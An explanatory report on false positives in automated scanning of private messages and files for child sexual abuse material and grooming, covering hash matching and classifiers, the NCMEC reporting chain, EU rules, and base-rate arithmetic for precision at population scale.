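# False positives when private content is scanned automatically at population scale

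## How scanning turns private messages and files into police reports

Email, messaging and cloud-storage companies use software to search the photos, videos and texts that customers send and store. The software looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, and some companies also look for adults who approach children for sexual purposes. A flag is the software's mark on a suspect item, and a report is a flagged case that the company sends on. Companies based in the United States must send reports to a non-profit organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to police around the world.

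A false positive is, roughly, an alarm about something innocent. The companies check billions of items a year and very few are CSAM, so even a detector that rarely errs can raise many false alarms. Police in Ireland, Switzerland and Germany have found no crime in a large share of the reports they receive. How far a false alarm gets depends on who reviews it at each stage.

### The detector

When someone in Germany attaches a photo to an email, the message reaches the mail company's server in a form the company can read. Software there computes the photo's hash, a short string of numbers that serves as a fingerprint of the file. In a process called hash matching, the software compares this hash with a list of hashes of pictures that people have already examined and identified as CSAM. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, has been in service for over 15 years, according to the European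 Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of voluntary scanning in the EU.

A cryptographic hash, such as MD5, changes completely with any change to the file, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as PhotoDNA's, stays nearly the same when someone crops a picture, resizes it or applies a filter, so it also finds near-copies. But someone has to decide how similar two hashes must be to count as a match, and with a loose setting, two unrelated pictures can match.

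A mistaken entry in the hash list would produce the same false match at every company that uses the list. NCMEC's analysts look at a file at least three times before they add its hash, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* (the CyberTipline is the channel through which NCMEC receives reports). By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. A company can hold the list without holding the pictures, because nobody can rebuild a picture from its hash.

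Hash matching finds only material that is already on the list. For new material, companies use a classifier, a program trained on many labelled examples to score how likely a new picture is to be CSAM. This is a much less exact judgement than matching, which depends only on whether a photo resembles a listed one. A classifier has to estimate things like the age of the person shown, so a family's beach photo or a picture of a young-looking adult can score high. The company chooses the score at which a picture is flagged, and a lower threshold catches more abuse but also flags more innocent pictures. Google and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, told the Commission that they use classifiers, and the chat company Discord has built one and released it for others to use free of charge. The measured error rates of classifiers and hash matching differ greatly.

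Grooming, an adult's approach to a child for sexual purposes, often leaves no picture to check, so the software analyses text. The Commission says the tools rate a conversation on several characteristics and combine the ratings into one probability that it is grooming. If the probability is above a threshold set by the company, the conversation can go to a human moderator. EU law allows such tools only to detect patterns, using indicators such as a large age difference or the likely presence of a child, and not to work out what the conversation is about.

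A growing share of reports concern grooming. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024. Worldwide, NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of "online enticement", its broader category, in 2025. Some of that growth comes from the US REPORT Act of 2024, which requires companies to report enticement as they do CSAM, and some of these reports presumably began with a user's complaint rather than with software. Still, more of the reports now concern conversations, which can't be identified as grooming by matching them against a list of known items.

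### From the company's reviewer to the prosecutor

Once the software has flagged the photo in the email, the first person who can drop the case is an employee of the mail company, if the company has anyone look. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* explains that American law requires companies to report CSAM once they become aware of it, but lets them send the report automatically when a hash matches. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, the five companies that filed figures under the EU rules for 2023 and 2024, all told the Commission that trained staff audit their hash matches, but an audit need not cover every item. The Commission describes only Google's review of possible new material as "systematic", and only for 2023.

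The reviewer has little reason to reject doubtful cases, because the company may break the law by dismissing a real case but not by forwarding a doubtful one. At a trial in New Mexico in March 2026, Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law for the company's excess tips, many of which state officials had called "trash" (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Meta had an obvious interest in that explanation, but the incentive is real.

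The report then goes to NCMEC, which mostly sorts reports. Staff and software work out where the upload happened, label the files by content and by the children's apparent age, and escalate urgent cases, of which there were more than 53,000 in 2025. NCMEC marks a report as a "referral" if the company supplied enough information for police to act on. It marks the report as "informational" if the company did not, or if the image is viral and has been reported many times before. An informational mark is about as close as NCMEC comes to dropping a case. Police can still receive these reports, although some agencies have opted out of them, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*. Informational reports are common. NCMEC counted only 49% of the 2022 reports as actionable, according to *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024).

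NCMEC's staff are often not allowed to open the photo. A US appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the company viewed it first, and NCMEC has to observe the same limit as the police. The lawyers' group MCDAA lists a second appeals ruling to the same effect, *United States v. Maher*, from 2024. Grossman and colleagues found that NCMEC no longer vets a file before sending the report on if the company does not state that a person viewed it. NCMEC's software can still recognise a picture that its analysts labelled earlier. But if a hash match flags a photo and nobody at the company opens it, the first person to see it may be a German police officer.

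That officer works for the federal criminal police, the BKA. According to a BKA leaflet, its staff first check whether the content is criminally relevant, meaning that it may be an offence under German law. A photo that fails this check goes no further. If the content passes, they work out which part of the country is responsible, which gives them a starting point for an investigation, and hand the case to the police there. Switzerland works in a similar way. According to fedpol's *Paedophile crime* (2025), the federal police examine each report in detail and forward it to the police of the right canton only if they find the suspicion substantiated.

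In the United States, reports go mainly to federal agencies and to 61 regional task forces on internet crimes against children. A task force can investigate a report, pass it to local police or decide that nobody should pursue it, and each task force sets its own priorities. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to deal with unprioritised NCMEC reports, some of which dated from 2018. Sweden also told the Commission that some reports describe nothing that is a crime under Swedish law, and that several can concern the same user. Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, but because reports can overlap in this way, the difference is not a count of errors.

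Finally, the local prosecutor receives what the local police have found out about the account holder and decides whether to bring charges. Few reports get this far. Grossman and colleagues give estimates that 5% to 7.6% of the American reports sent to the task forces lead to an arrest. One of their interviewees said that a company can detect and report an image in milliseconds, while an investigation takes months. They also found that a report that leads nowhere can look almost the same to an officer as one that would uncover ongoing abuse. A report that ends without an arrest may therefore have been false, true but with too little information to pursue, or true but never investigated.

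### Servers and phones

All of this assumes that the company can read the photo. In the email example it can, because the message is stored on its server in readable form. This is server-side scanning, and the detection in the Commission's figures works this way. End-to-end encryption prevents it because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read or scan the messages it carries.

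Client-side scanning is the proposed way to check end-to-end encrypted messages. The user's phone or computer scans each message before encrypting it or after decrypting it, and alerts the company or an authority if something matches. The scan can use the same hashes or classifier as one run on a company's servers, but it searches the owner's device and covers messages that no outsider could otherwise read.

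### How much the companies scan and report

Microsoft processed 9.6 billion content items worldwide in 2024, down from 11.7 billion the year before, and identified just over 26,000 of them as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. LinkedIn checked more than 22 million images and 2 million videos from the EU in the same year and identified one image as CSAM. These figures give only a rough idea of how rare CSAM is among the things people send, because the detectors miss some of it. Google, Meta and Yubo did not tell the Commission how much they scan.

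Reports to NCMEC are far more numerous, because they come from many companies and because Meta alone identified 1.5 million items concerning EU users in 2024. The like-for-like series counts reports from companies and leaves out those from the public:

| Year | Company reports to NCMEC |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 35.9 million |
| 2024 | 19.85 million |
| 2025 | 21.2 million |

NCMEC attributes the fall in reports in 2024 partly to messaging services that moved to end-to-end encryption and stopped detecting abuse material. The European figures fit that explanation well. Reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services dropped from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, while reports from social media and gaming platforms rose slightly. NCMEC also introduced "bundling" for viral content in 2024, which the campaign group Fight the New Drug mentions as another reason for the lower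 total.

The small recovery in report numbers in 2025 came mostly from Amazon's AI services, which filed more than 1.1 million reports after finding suspected CSAM in datasets for training AI models. Those reports had nothing to do with anyone's messages and contained no information about an offender or victim that police could act on. Without them, the total is about 20 million, close to the 2024 figure.

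Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the total. The reports contained 29.4 million images, 48% of them unique, and 26.3 million videos, 28% of them unique. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns against treating such numbers as a measure of how common the crime is. For the same reason, a drop in reports from one year to the next doesn't necessarily mean fewer false ones.

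### The European rules

In the EU, a company needs a legal exemption to scan private messages. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of communications, and since 21 December 2020 it has applied to webmail and messaging apps. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232, the interim regulation, let companies voluntarily search for CSAM and grooming by exempting them from the relevant articles. Lawmakers meant it as a stopgap until they agreed on a permanent law, which they are still negotiating. After one extension, it ran until 3 April 2026.

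The EU-wide exemption then lapsed for almost four months. The European Parliament had rejected a further extension on 26 March, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian tracker of EU legislation. The replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, appeared in the EU's official journal on 28 July 2026, took effect three days later and applies until 3 April 2028.

The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) again leaves scanning voluntary. A person must confirm new material and suspected grooming before a company reports them. This requirement does not cover known material, so a company could still report a photo like the one in the email based on a hash match alone, subject to a general duty of human oversight.

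The regulation also excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The European Parliament added this wording in its vote of 9 July (*Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive*, 2026). On a plain reading, "will be" covers a message that has not yet left the sender's phone, so the exemption does not apply to client-side scanning of encrypted apps either. France supported the regulation as a whole but recorded its "serious concern" about this exclusion in a statement to the Council of the EU (2026).

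Searching private devices for something else, such as the weights of a prohibited AI model (the numbers that make up the trained model), would raise the same question about errors, because software would again check an enormous number of items, almost none of which were the target.

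## Why rare targets make most alarms false

In 2024, Microsoft's software found about 26,000 CSAM items among the 9.6 billion it scanned. Assuming for simplicity that it missed none, the base rate, which is the share of scanned items that really are what the scan looks for, was 2.7 per million.

The software will also wrongly flag some innocent items, and the share of innocent items it flags is its false positive rate. Microsoft told the European Commission that it had too little data to calculate an error rate, so the rates below are hypothetical. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the software flags 9.6 million innocent items along with the 26,000 items that are CSAM. Precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged, is then 0.27%, or about one in 370.

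| False positive rate | False flags in a year | True flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6 million | 26,000 | 0.27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 96,000 | 26,000 | 21% |
| 1 in 370,000 | 26,000 | 26,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 9,600 | 26,000 | 73% |
| 1 in 50 billion | 0.2 | 26,000 | over 99.999% |

People often quote the rate in the last row for PhotoDNA, but no independent review has confirmed it, according to *Explaining the technology for detecting child sexual abuse online*, a guide from the children's rights organisation CRIN.

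In the middle row, half the flags are false because the false positive rate equals the base rate, at about 2.7 per million. If a detector wrongly flags innocent items more often than real targets occur, most of its flags are false.

The figures so far assume that the software catches every target. Real detectors miss some, and the share they catch is called recall. With a recall of 80%, there would be 20,800 true flags instead of 26,000, and the precision of the one-in-a-million detector would drop from 73% to 68%. That change is small compared with the differences between the rows of the table, because raising recall from 80% to 100% adds only a quarter to the true flags, while false positive rates can differ by a factor of a million or more.

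The base rate matters just as much, and it differs between services. A detector whose flags are right 73% of the time at Microsoft would have a precision of 4% on LinkedIn's 24 million EU images and videos. With the same error rates, it would raise about 24 false flags there for the single CSAM image found.

### The sum as a formula

The same count works for any scan. Call the number of scanned items N. The real targets number N × base rate, and the detector flags a share of them equal to its recall. The innocent items number N × (1 − base rate), and the detector flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. Precision is the true flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels out:

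precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Scanning ten times as much of the same traffic produces ten times as many false flags but does not change precision, because the amount scanned (N) cancels. Scanning a whole population lowers precision only because it adds huge numbers of people who have never handled CSAM, which lowers the base rate. Searching only suspects raises the base rate, and precision with it.

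Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

P(CSAM | flag) = P(flag | CSAM) × P(CSAM) / P(flag)

The left-hand side is precision, the probability that a flagged item is CSAM. On the right, P(flag | CSAM) is recall and P(CSAM) is the base rate. Both CSAM and innocent items can trigger a flag, so P(flag) is the sum of the two products in the denominator of the first formula. People go wrong when they mistake P(flag | innocent), which may be tiny, for P(innocent | flag), which may be close to one.

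*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) uses a third version, in odds. The odds that a flagged item is a target equal the odds before the scan multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. In the Microsoft example, the odds that a random item is CSAM are about 1 to 369,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a flag improves those odds a thousandfold, to about 1 to 369. A flag is therefore strong evidence, but about 369 of every 370 flags are still wrong.

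The paper applies this to an old dispute among forensic statisticians. Stockmarr argued that a DNA match is weaker evidence if the police found it by searching a database, and Balding argued that the search does not weaken it. The paper answers that DNA searches usually produce far fewer than one chance match, whereas mass surveillance produces a great many. Counting chance matches works well when there are only a few real targets. But with 26,000 real targets, most flags are correct even if there are 9,600 chance matches, so it is more useful to compare the number of chance matches with the number of real ones.

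### What "99.9% accurate" leaves out

To promote its proposal for a permanent scanning law, the European Commission (2023) published an infographic claiming that the accuracy of existing technologies "can reach 99.9%". The infographic didn't define accuracy or give a base rate.

Accuracy usually means the share of all items that a detector labels correctly. By that measure, a program that never flags anything is 99.9997% accurate on Microsoft's traffic, because it mislabels only 26,000 of 9.6 billion items. If a claim of 99.9% accuracy instead means that the detector correctly ignores 99.9% of innocent items, the false positive rate is 1 in 1,000 and Microsoft's software raises 9.6 million false flags in the year. If it means that 99.9% of the flags are correct, there are about 26 false flags in the year.

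The European Commission has given the same number two meanings. In *Comments of the services of the Commission*, a reply to a critical study that the European Parliament had ordered, officials wrote that accuracy for new CSAM can be set to 99.9%, "meaning a 0,1% false positive rate". Shortly afterwards they explained that the figure was a percentage of the messages flagged for review, not of all messages checked. The second explanation fits CRIN's report that 99.9% is the precision of a classifier made by the American organisation Thorn, which at that setting caught 80% of the CSAM in a test.

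Even if the figure is a precision, it can't be carried over from a test to live traffic. Suppose the test contained 1,000 CSAM pictures and 1,000 innocent ones. A classifier that flags 800 of the CSAM pictures with 99.9% precision wrongly flags about 0.8 of the innocent ones, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 1,250. If the same classifier then ran on Microsoft's 9.6 billion items, it would raise about 7.7 million false flags and 20,800 true ones, and its precision would fall to 0.27%. To keep 99.9% precision on that traffic, it could flag only one innocent item in about 460 million.

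An example in the Parliament's study, quoted by CRIN, shows how much the number of false flags depends on what a 0.1% error rate measures. A platform carries a billion messages a day, 10,000 of them with CSAM, and a detector finds 8,000 of those. If the detector also wrongly flags 0.1% of all messages, that makes a million false flags a day. The study estimated that checking them at ten seconds each would take 400 people, or 800 after allowing for training, holidays and weekends. If instead 0.1% of the flags were false, there would be eight false flags a day.

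Opponents of scanning have also confused precision with the false positive rate. The digital rights network EDRi's *Commissioner Johansson cannot be trusted with the EU's proposed CSA Regulation* applied a precision of 99.99% to an estimated 450 million images a day on WhatsApp in the EU and gave a figure of 45,000 false alerts a day. That figure is correct for a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, but a detector with 99.99% precision would raise a false alert about once a week on the same number of images, at Microsoft's base rate.

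### How the errors add up for one person

Someone who sends 27 items a day sends about 10,000 a year, and each one is a chance for the detector to make a mistake. If the false positive rate is f, the chance that the detector ignores an innocent item is 1 − f. If the errors are independent, the chance that it ignores all n items is (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

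At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the sender should expect about ten false flags a year, and at least one is practically certain. At one in a million, the chance of a false flag is about 1% a year, or 9.5% over ten years if the sender keeps sending at the same pace. At 1 in 50 billion, it is one in five million a year. When the chance is small, it nearly equals the number of items scanned multiplied by the false positive rate.

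If 100 million senders each have a 1% chance of being falsely flagged in a year, about a million of them will be each year.

Precision is also lower when we count people instead of items. Suppose that Microsoft's 26,000 CSAM items came from 2,600 accounts, ten from each, and that each false flag fell on a different account. At a false positive rate of one in a million, 73% of the flagged items would be CSAM, but only 2,600 of the 12,200 flagged accounts, or 21%, would have sent any. Accounts that send CSAM tend to collect several flags and innocent ones only one, so some systems wait for several matches before reporting anyone.

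### Axelsson's break-in alarms

The problem first came up in medicine. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on software that predicts violent crime, credits Altman and Bland with showing that even good tests give poor results when doctors screen for rare conditions. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the same reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins.

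Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people vastly outnumber sick ones. Ignoring that imbalance is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson admitted that the result surprised him too.

He then imagined a small site with a few dozen computers that write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, two of them real attacks. A detector that catches both attacks and has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises one false alarm a day, so two alarms in three are real. If it catches only 70% of attacks, about 58% of its alarms are real. But at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises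 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real even if it catches both attacks.

Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such systems much more than their ability to spot attacks does. One person could in theory look into 100 alarms, so he worried less about the workload than about staff ceasing to look once they found that nearly every alarm was false. He had no experiments on security staff to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills.

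Axelsson also compared the requirement with published tests. Detectors that flagged any unusual behaviour raised false alarms at least ten times too often, and some of them a thousand times too often. Some detectors that looked for listed patterns of known attacks came close to meeting the requirement. Classifiers are much like the first kind of detector, and hash matching is much like the second. But Axelsson called his starting probabilities subjective and wrote that proving detectors could never meet the standard would take as much work as proving that they could.

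### Anderson's billion false alarms a day

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the universities of Cambridge and Edinburgh, brought the argument into the European debate on private messages with *Chat Control or Child Protection?* (2022). The paper responded to *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) by Levy and Robinson, two technical directors from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Levy and Robinson had suggested running language models on people's phones to detect grooming, and the proposed EU law would also have extended scanning to text.

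Europeans send and receive about 10 billion messages a day, Anderson wrote, so even a false positive rate of 0.001% would send 100,000 messages a day to moderators. He thought a filter needed a rate of 0.01% to be deployable and 0.001% to be effective. From his group's work on extremist forums, fraud and spam, he judged that it would be hard to get the error rate of software that analyses only text much below 5–10%.

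Unlike Axelsson's, this calculation does not use a base rate. It concerns the number of false flags and the people needed to read them, and would hold even if most flags were correct. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) applies the same reasoning when it proposes calling a scanning system technically infeasible if it makes more errors than law enforcement can process.

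Whether 100,000 flags a day is too many depends on how long each one takes to review. Anderson noted that Britain's National Crime Agency needs 200 staff to triage 100,000 NCMEC alerts a year. At that pace, 100,000 a day would take 73,000 people. At ten seconds per item, the figure in the Parliament's study, it would take about 40. Ten seconds may be enough to clear a holiday photo, but probably not to judge a conversation between an adult and a teenager.

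The most striking number in Anderson's paper, a billion false alarms a day, is also the weakest, because it applies an error rate for flagged messages to all messages. A leaked Commission document put the accuracy of grooming detection at about 90% and explained that 9 out of 10 items the system recognises are grooming, as Mobile Europe's *EC wants AI reading every European's chat messages* reported. That figure is a precision, the share of flagged items that are flagged correctly. Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who opposed the law, treated it as one in his press release *Leak on chat control*. He took a tenth of the 29 million reports that companies were then making each year and predicted more than 3 million wrongful disclosures a year. Anderson took a tenth of all 10 billion daily messages, got a billion false alarms a day, or 625 for every police officer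 in Europe, and wrote that the Commission had its arithmetic wrong.

Breyer, not Anderson, did the right multiplication under the Commission's own definition. But the definition doesn't make the 90% believable. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the false positive rate can be at most a ninth of the base rate. If one message in 10,000 were grooming, which seems far too many, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent message in 90,000. Microsoft's own grooming tool had a reported accuracy of 88%, but CRIN notes that Microsoft advised against using that figure in discussions of EU policy because it came from one English-language technique trained on a small set of known cases. Precision measured on such a set will fall sharply on real traffic, just as the 99.9% did.

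Anderson's 5–10% is similarly uncertain, because he doesn't say which error rate he means. *Text mining is harder than you think*, a 2022 post on his research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, converts a precision of 92% in detecting hate speech into "a false-alarm rate of 8%". That is correct if "false-alarm rate" means the share of flags that are false. If he derived the 5–10% the same way, it is a share of flagged messages and can't be multiplied by every message sent in Europe. The billion is best read as the number of false alarms there would be if one innocent message in ten set off the detector. This uncertainty doesn't affect the figure of 100,000 a day at 0.001%.

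### What the argument assumes

The formula is simple algebra, but whether most flags are false in a particular system depends on facts about that system, starting with how rare the target is. For CSAM, it is fairly safe to assume that the target is rare. Microsoft's count of 26,000 includes only what its software found, but even if the true number were ten times higher, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of 2.6%.

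Most alarms are false only if the false positive rate is also above break-even, and the two kinds of detection differ on this. At a rate of 1 in 50 billion, Microsoft would see about one false flag every five years. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a paper on air passenger screening, therefore goes too far in describing even extremely accurate mass surveillance as "guaranteed to produce a high number of false positives".

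In the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies*, its IT director wrote that critics raised the same objection to PhotoDNA years ago and "the false positive apocalypse has never materialized". This is a good reply for hash matching, where the error rate may well be far below break-even, the rate at which half the flags are false, but not for classifiers. He also complained that critics call error rates unacceptable without saying what rate they would accept. That complaint still applies to the open letter that more than 500 scientists signed in September 2025, at least to the passages quoted in Patrick Breyer's *'Danger to Democracy'* (2025), which call the rates "unacceptably high" but give no threshold. Break-even is a natural candidate, though whether it is acceptable surely depends on what happens to the people flagged.

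Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, argues that nobody can establish an error rate for new material beforehand, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of pictures that no one has identified. That is a serious obstacle to measuring recall, but less of an obstacle to measuring the false positive rate, which requires a large sample of ordinary innocent pictures. Those are plentiful, though collecting private ones raises its own problems.

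The assumption that errors are independent is also empirical, and it is probably false. Classifiers learn whatever happens to go with the label in their training data. Wilde reports that research classifiers at a German prosecutors' office flagged flowers and babies in nappies. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2021) expected scanning for Europol's list of some 5,000 words about drugs and guns to produce many false positives among hunters, gun collectors and writers.

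The formula for precision uses only average rates, so it holds whether or not errors are independent, but each person's chance of a false flag does depend on independence. Suppose each person sends 10,000 items a year, the false positive rate is one in a million, and all the errors fall on the 1% of people who photograph things the scanner mistakes for its targets. Those people each have a 63% chance of a false flag every year, and everyone else has none. Fewer people are affected than if the errors were independent, but the same people are flagged repeatedly.

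Finally, the argument assumes that nothing removes the false flags before they do harm. Levy and Robinson objected that much of the literature wrongly assumes that detections go straight to the police, when three further steps usually follow detection. The Commission planned for an EU Centre to filter reports before police saw them, although, according to Breyer, it confirmed that companies would not have to check flagged conversations before sending them to the Centre. Anderson rejected the idea that human moderators could solve the problem, because the companies and agencies suffer little of the harm from a mistake.

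Unlike the base rate, this premise is partly a choice, since lawmakers and companies decide how much review to pay for. Suppose reviewers checked all 9.6 million false flags in the first row of the table and wrongly forwarded 1% of them to the police. The police would receive 96,000 false reports along with the 26,000 true ones, and reviewers would have opened innocent people's photos, files and messages to check the 9.6 million false flags.

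## Different things called a false positive

So far the arithmetic has counted a flag as right if the picture is CSAM and wrong if it isn't. Police and campaigners often use "false positive" for any report that leads to no offence being found, even if the software recognised the picture correctly. The questions below, asked in order, separate the five ways this can happen. The first "no" gives the outcome.

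| Question | Outcome if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the file show what the software flagged it for? | Detector error |
| Is it a crime where the company reports it, given who shared it and why? | Lawful context |
| Is it also a crime where the user lives? | Lawful at home |
| Did the account holder knowingly store or send it? | Innocent account holder |
| Can the police act on the report? | Dead end |

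### Detector errors

Amazon's 1.1 million reports in 2025 about its AI training data came from a scan of billions of items on the public web. People checked the flagged items only after the company had reported them. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, who was investigating the quality of companies' reports, that 99.6% of its reports were false positives. It retracted all but 4,376, which were CSAM.

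The software was looking for known CSAM, which is supposed to be the more exact kind of detection, but Amazon had set a loose threshold for matches. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a spokesperson called the threshold "over-inclusive" and said it produced many false positives. Before the correction, a commentator at Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, had taken every report to be a match with known CSAM.

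A reviewer could have stopped nearly all of these reports. Amazon now has people check such matches before it files a report, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Reviewers already verified matches on Amazon's photo storage service, from which it reported 21,437 images in 2025.

A nude picture of someone who could be 17 or 19 is harder to classify. Irish police label these "age undetermined", a separate category from material that is not child abuse. Neither the detector nor the reviewer can determine the person's age from the picture, so any count of detector errors depends on how reviewers classify such pictures.

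Irrelevant content can also reach the police because of errors outside the detector. In October 2025 NCMEC noticed gore unrelated to children in some of Meta's reports. Meta (2026) told Grassley that the cause was a fault in how its system bundled files.

### Lawful pictures and innocent people

*Understanding the intentions of Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM) sharers* (Buckley, Andrus and Williams, 2021), a study by Facebook staff, gives the example of two 16-year-olds in a relationship who send each other sexual pictures. A detector that flags the pictures correctly identifies what they show. The study calls such pictures "technically illegal", but some countries exempt consensual exchanges between teenagers, so the same pictures can be a crime in one country and lawful in another.

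The pictures would also be evidence of a serious crime if one of the two teenagers had coerced the other. A reviewer can't tell whether that happened from the pictures alone but might be able to from the conversation, and Snapchat now labels reports that concern contact between minors. Otherwise, the police have to find out by investigating the teenagers' relationship. Photos taken for a doctor, like those that led Google to report a father, raise the same difficulty.

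Meineck writes in *How the spectre of millionfold abuse haunts European policy-makers* that abusers often take ordinary, non-sexual photos of their victims. These photos are not punishable, but an investigator would presumably want to see them.

The effect of differences between national laws is difficult to isolate in the published figures. In a reply to ECLAG, an alliance of child-protection groups, EDRi cites LinkedIn's figure that only 41% of what PhotoDNA flagged there in 2021 was illegal in the EU, and concludes that much of the material in the hash databases is not CSAM. The same figure could also result from PhotoDNA matching the wrong pictures, or from some pictures being illegal in the United States but lawful in Europe. The percentage may also rest on very few pictures, since LinkedIn identified only two CSAM items from the EU in 2023 and one in 2024.

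Someone would have to open each picture and apply both laws to tell these explanations apart. A company's reviewer could do that before reporting, but American law gives the company little reason to hold back a picture just because it is legal in another country, such as Sweden. So the first person to apply Swedish law is usually a Swedish police officer.

If someone hijacks an account and uses it to post abuse material, the picture is illegal everywhere, but the account's owner has done nothing wrong. Wilde reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations for this reason in 2024. The picture itself doesn't show that the account was hijacked. The company might notice an unfamiliar login before it files a report. Otherwise, the police have to establish who was using the account.

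Buckley and colleagues describe a user who is harder to classify. Someone in a group that shares adult pornography receives a picture of a 17-year-old, believes the person is an adult and forwards it. The user did send the picture, so the account was not hijacked. Whether the user is innocent depends on what the law requires a sender to have known.

### Reports that police cannot pursue

A report of a likely crime is of no use to police if it doesn't help them find anyone. NCMEC at first judged more than 90% of the reports from the AI company xAI unusable because they contained so little about the users, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). The company then resubmitted all its past reports with fuller user data, including locations. Neither the problem nor the fix, which only the company could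 make, involved the detector.

The share of the dating app Grindr's reports that included some form of location information fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. A spokeswoman for the European Commission told Meineck in 2022 that about 75% of NCMEC's reports were usable in the EU. Some of the rest lacked an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and others had one that nobody could link to a person any more.

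A report can also go to the wrong country. Latvia told the European Commission that only some of the reports it receives contain signs of a link to Latvia. Romania's count covers material on the servers of Romanian companies whose customers were mostly in other countries.

It can be hard to tell a dead end from a detector error, as with Meta's reports about users who may be lying about their age. Meta's software estimates age from things like profile information and contacts. If the software classifies a self-declared adult in an exploitation case as probably a minor, Meta reports the case. Police complained that they couldn't get a judge's permission to request the user's records because the reports didn't explain why Meta thought the user was probably a minor.

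According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of its complaint, NCMEC calls these reports false positives, while Meta says they needed a better explanation. If the user was an adult, the software was wrong; otherwise Meta is right and the report led nowhere. Police could not get the records that might have settled this. Since December 2025 Meta has labelled such reports when nothing in the conversation or profile confirms the software's estimate of the user's age.

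### Meta's study of copies and motives

Meta's research on its reports from late 2020 and early 2021 is often cited in this debate. It consists of two separate analyses, one of content and one of people.

Meta analysed two months of reports from Facebook and Instagram, which EDRi identifies as October and November 2020. In *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it*, Meta says more than 90% of the content was the same as, or visually similar to, content reported earlier. Copies of six videos made up more than half of the content. Meta calls the two months representative, but it did not publish how many reports it examined or how similar two items had to be to count as visually similar.

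The detector is right each time it recognises one of the six videos, so these copies are not false positives in any ordinary sense. Meineck points out that each re-sharing is a separate crime.

Buckley and colleagues began their study of motives by drawing up a classification of users with NCMEC and the psychologist Ethel Quayle. Facebook's investigators examined more than 200 accounts the company had reported between 2019 and mid-2020 and noted behaviour that seemed to accompany each motive, such as hiding one's identity, searching for sexualised terms about children or joining groups devoted to them. They then evaluated 150 accounts reported for uploading CSAM in July and August 2020 and January 2021. They estimated that the people behind more than 75% of them had shown no intention to harm a child and seemed to have acted for other reasons, such as outrage or a bad joke.

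If the 150 accounts were a random sample, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either side of 75%, but Meta doesn't say how it picked them. The investigators' judgement is a bigger source of uncertainty, because they saw only what people did on the platform. A careful offender who left no trace there could pass as harmless. Buckley and colleagues warn against treating the result as a precise measure. The sample also contained only people reported for uploading CSAM, and none reported for grooming alone.

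Meta's "non-malicious" group includes people who share abuse material to condemn it or to make a joke, which Buckley and colleagues say is still illegal. It also includes teenagers in consensual relationships and users who may not realise that a picture shows a minor. Those last two kinds of user could fall under lawful context or innocent account holder, but Meta published no breakdown. The 75% therefore can't be used as even a rough false positive rate.

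Meta has published little on either question since, and its web page still cites the same 150 accounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists more than 2.6 million reports for the last quarter of 2025. Over 2 million concerned photos and videos and over 660,000 concerned inappropriate contact with children, but there is no breakdown by copies or motive. Meta also wrote in its letter to Grassley that it may leave an account open if the motive was not malicious, although it reports the content regardless.

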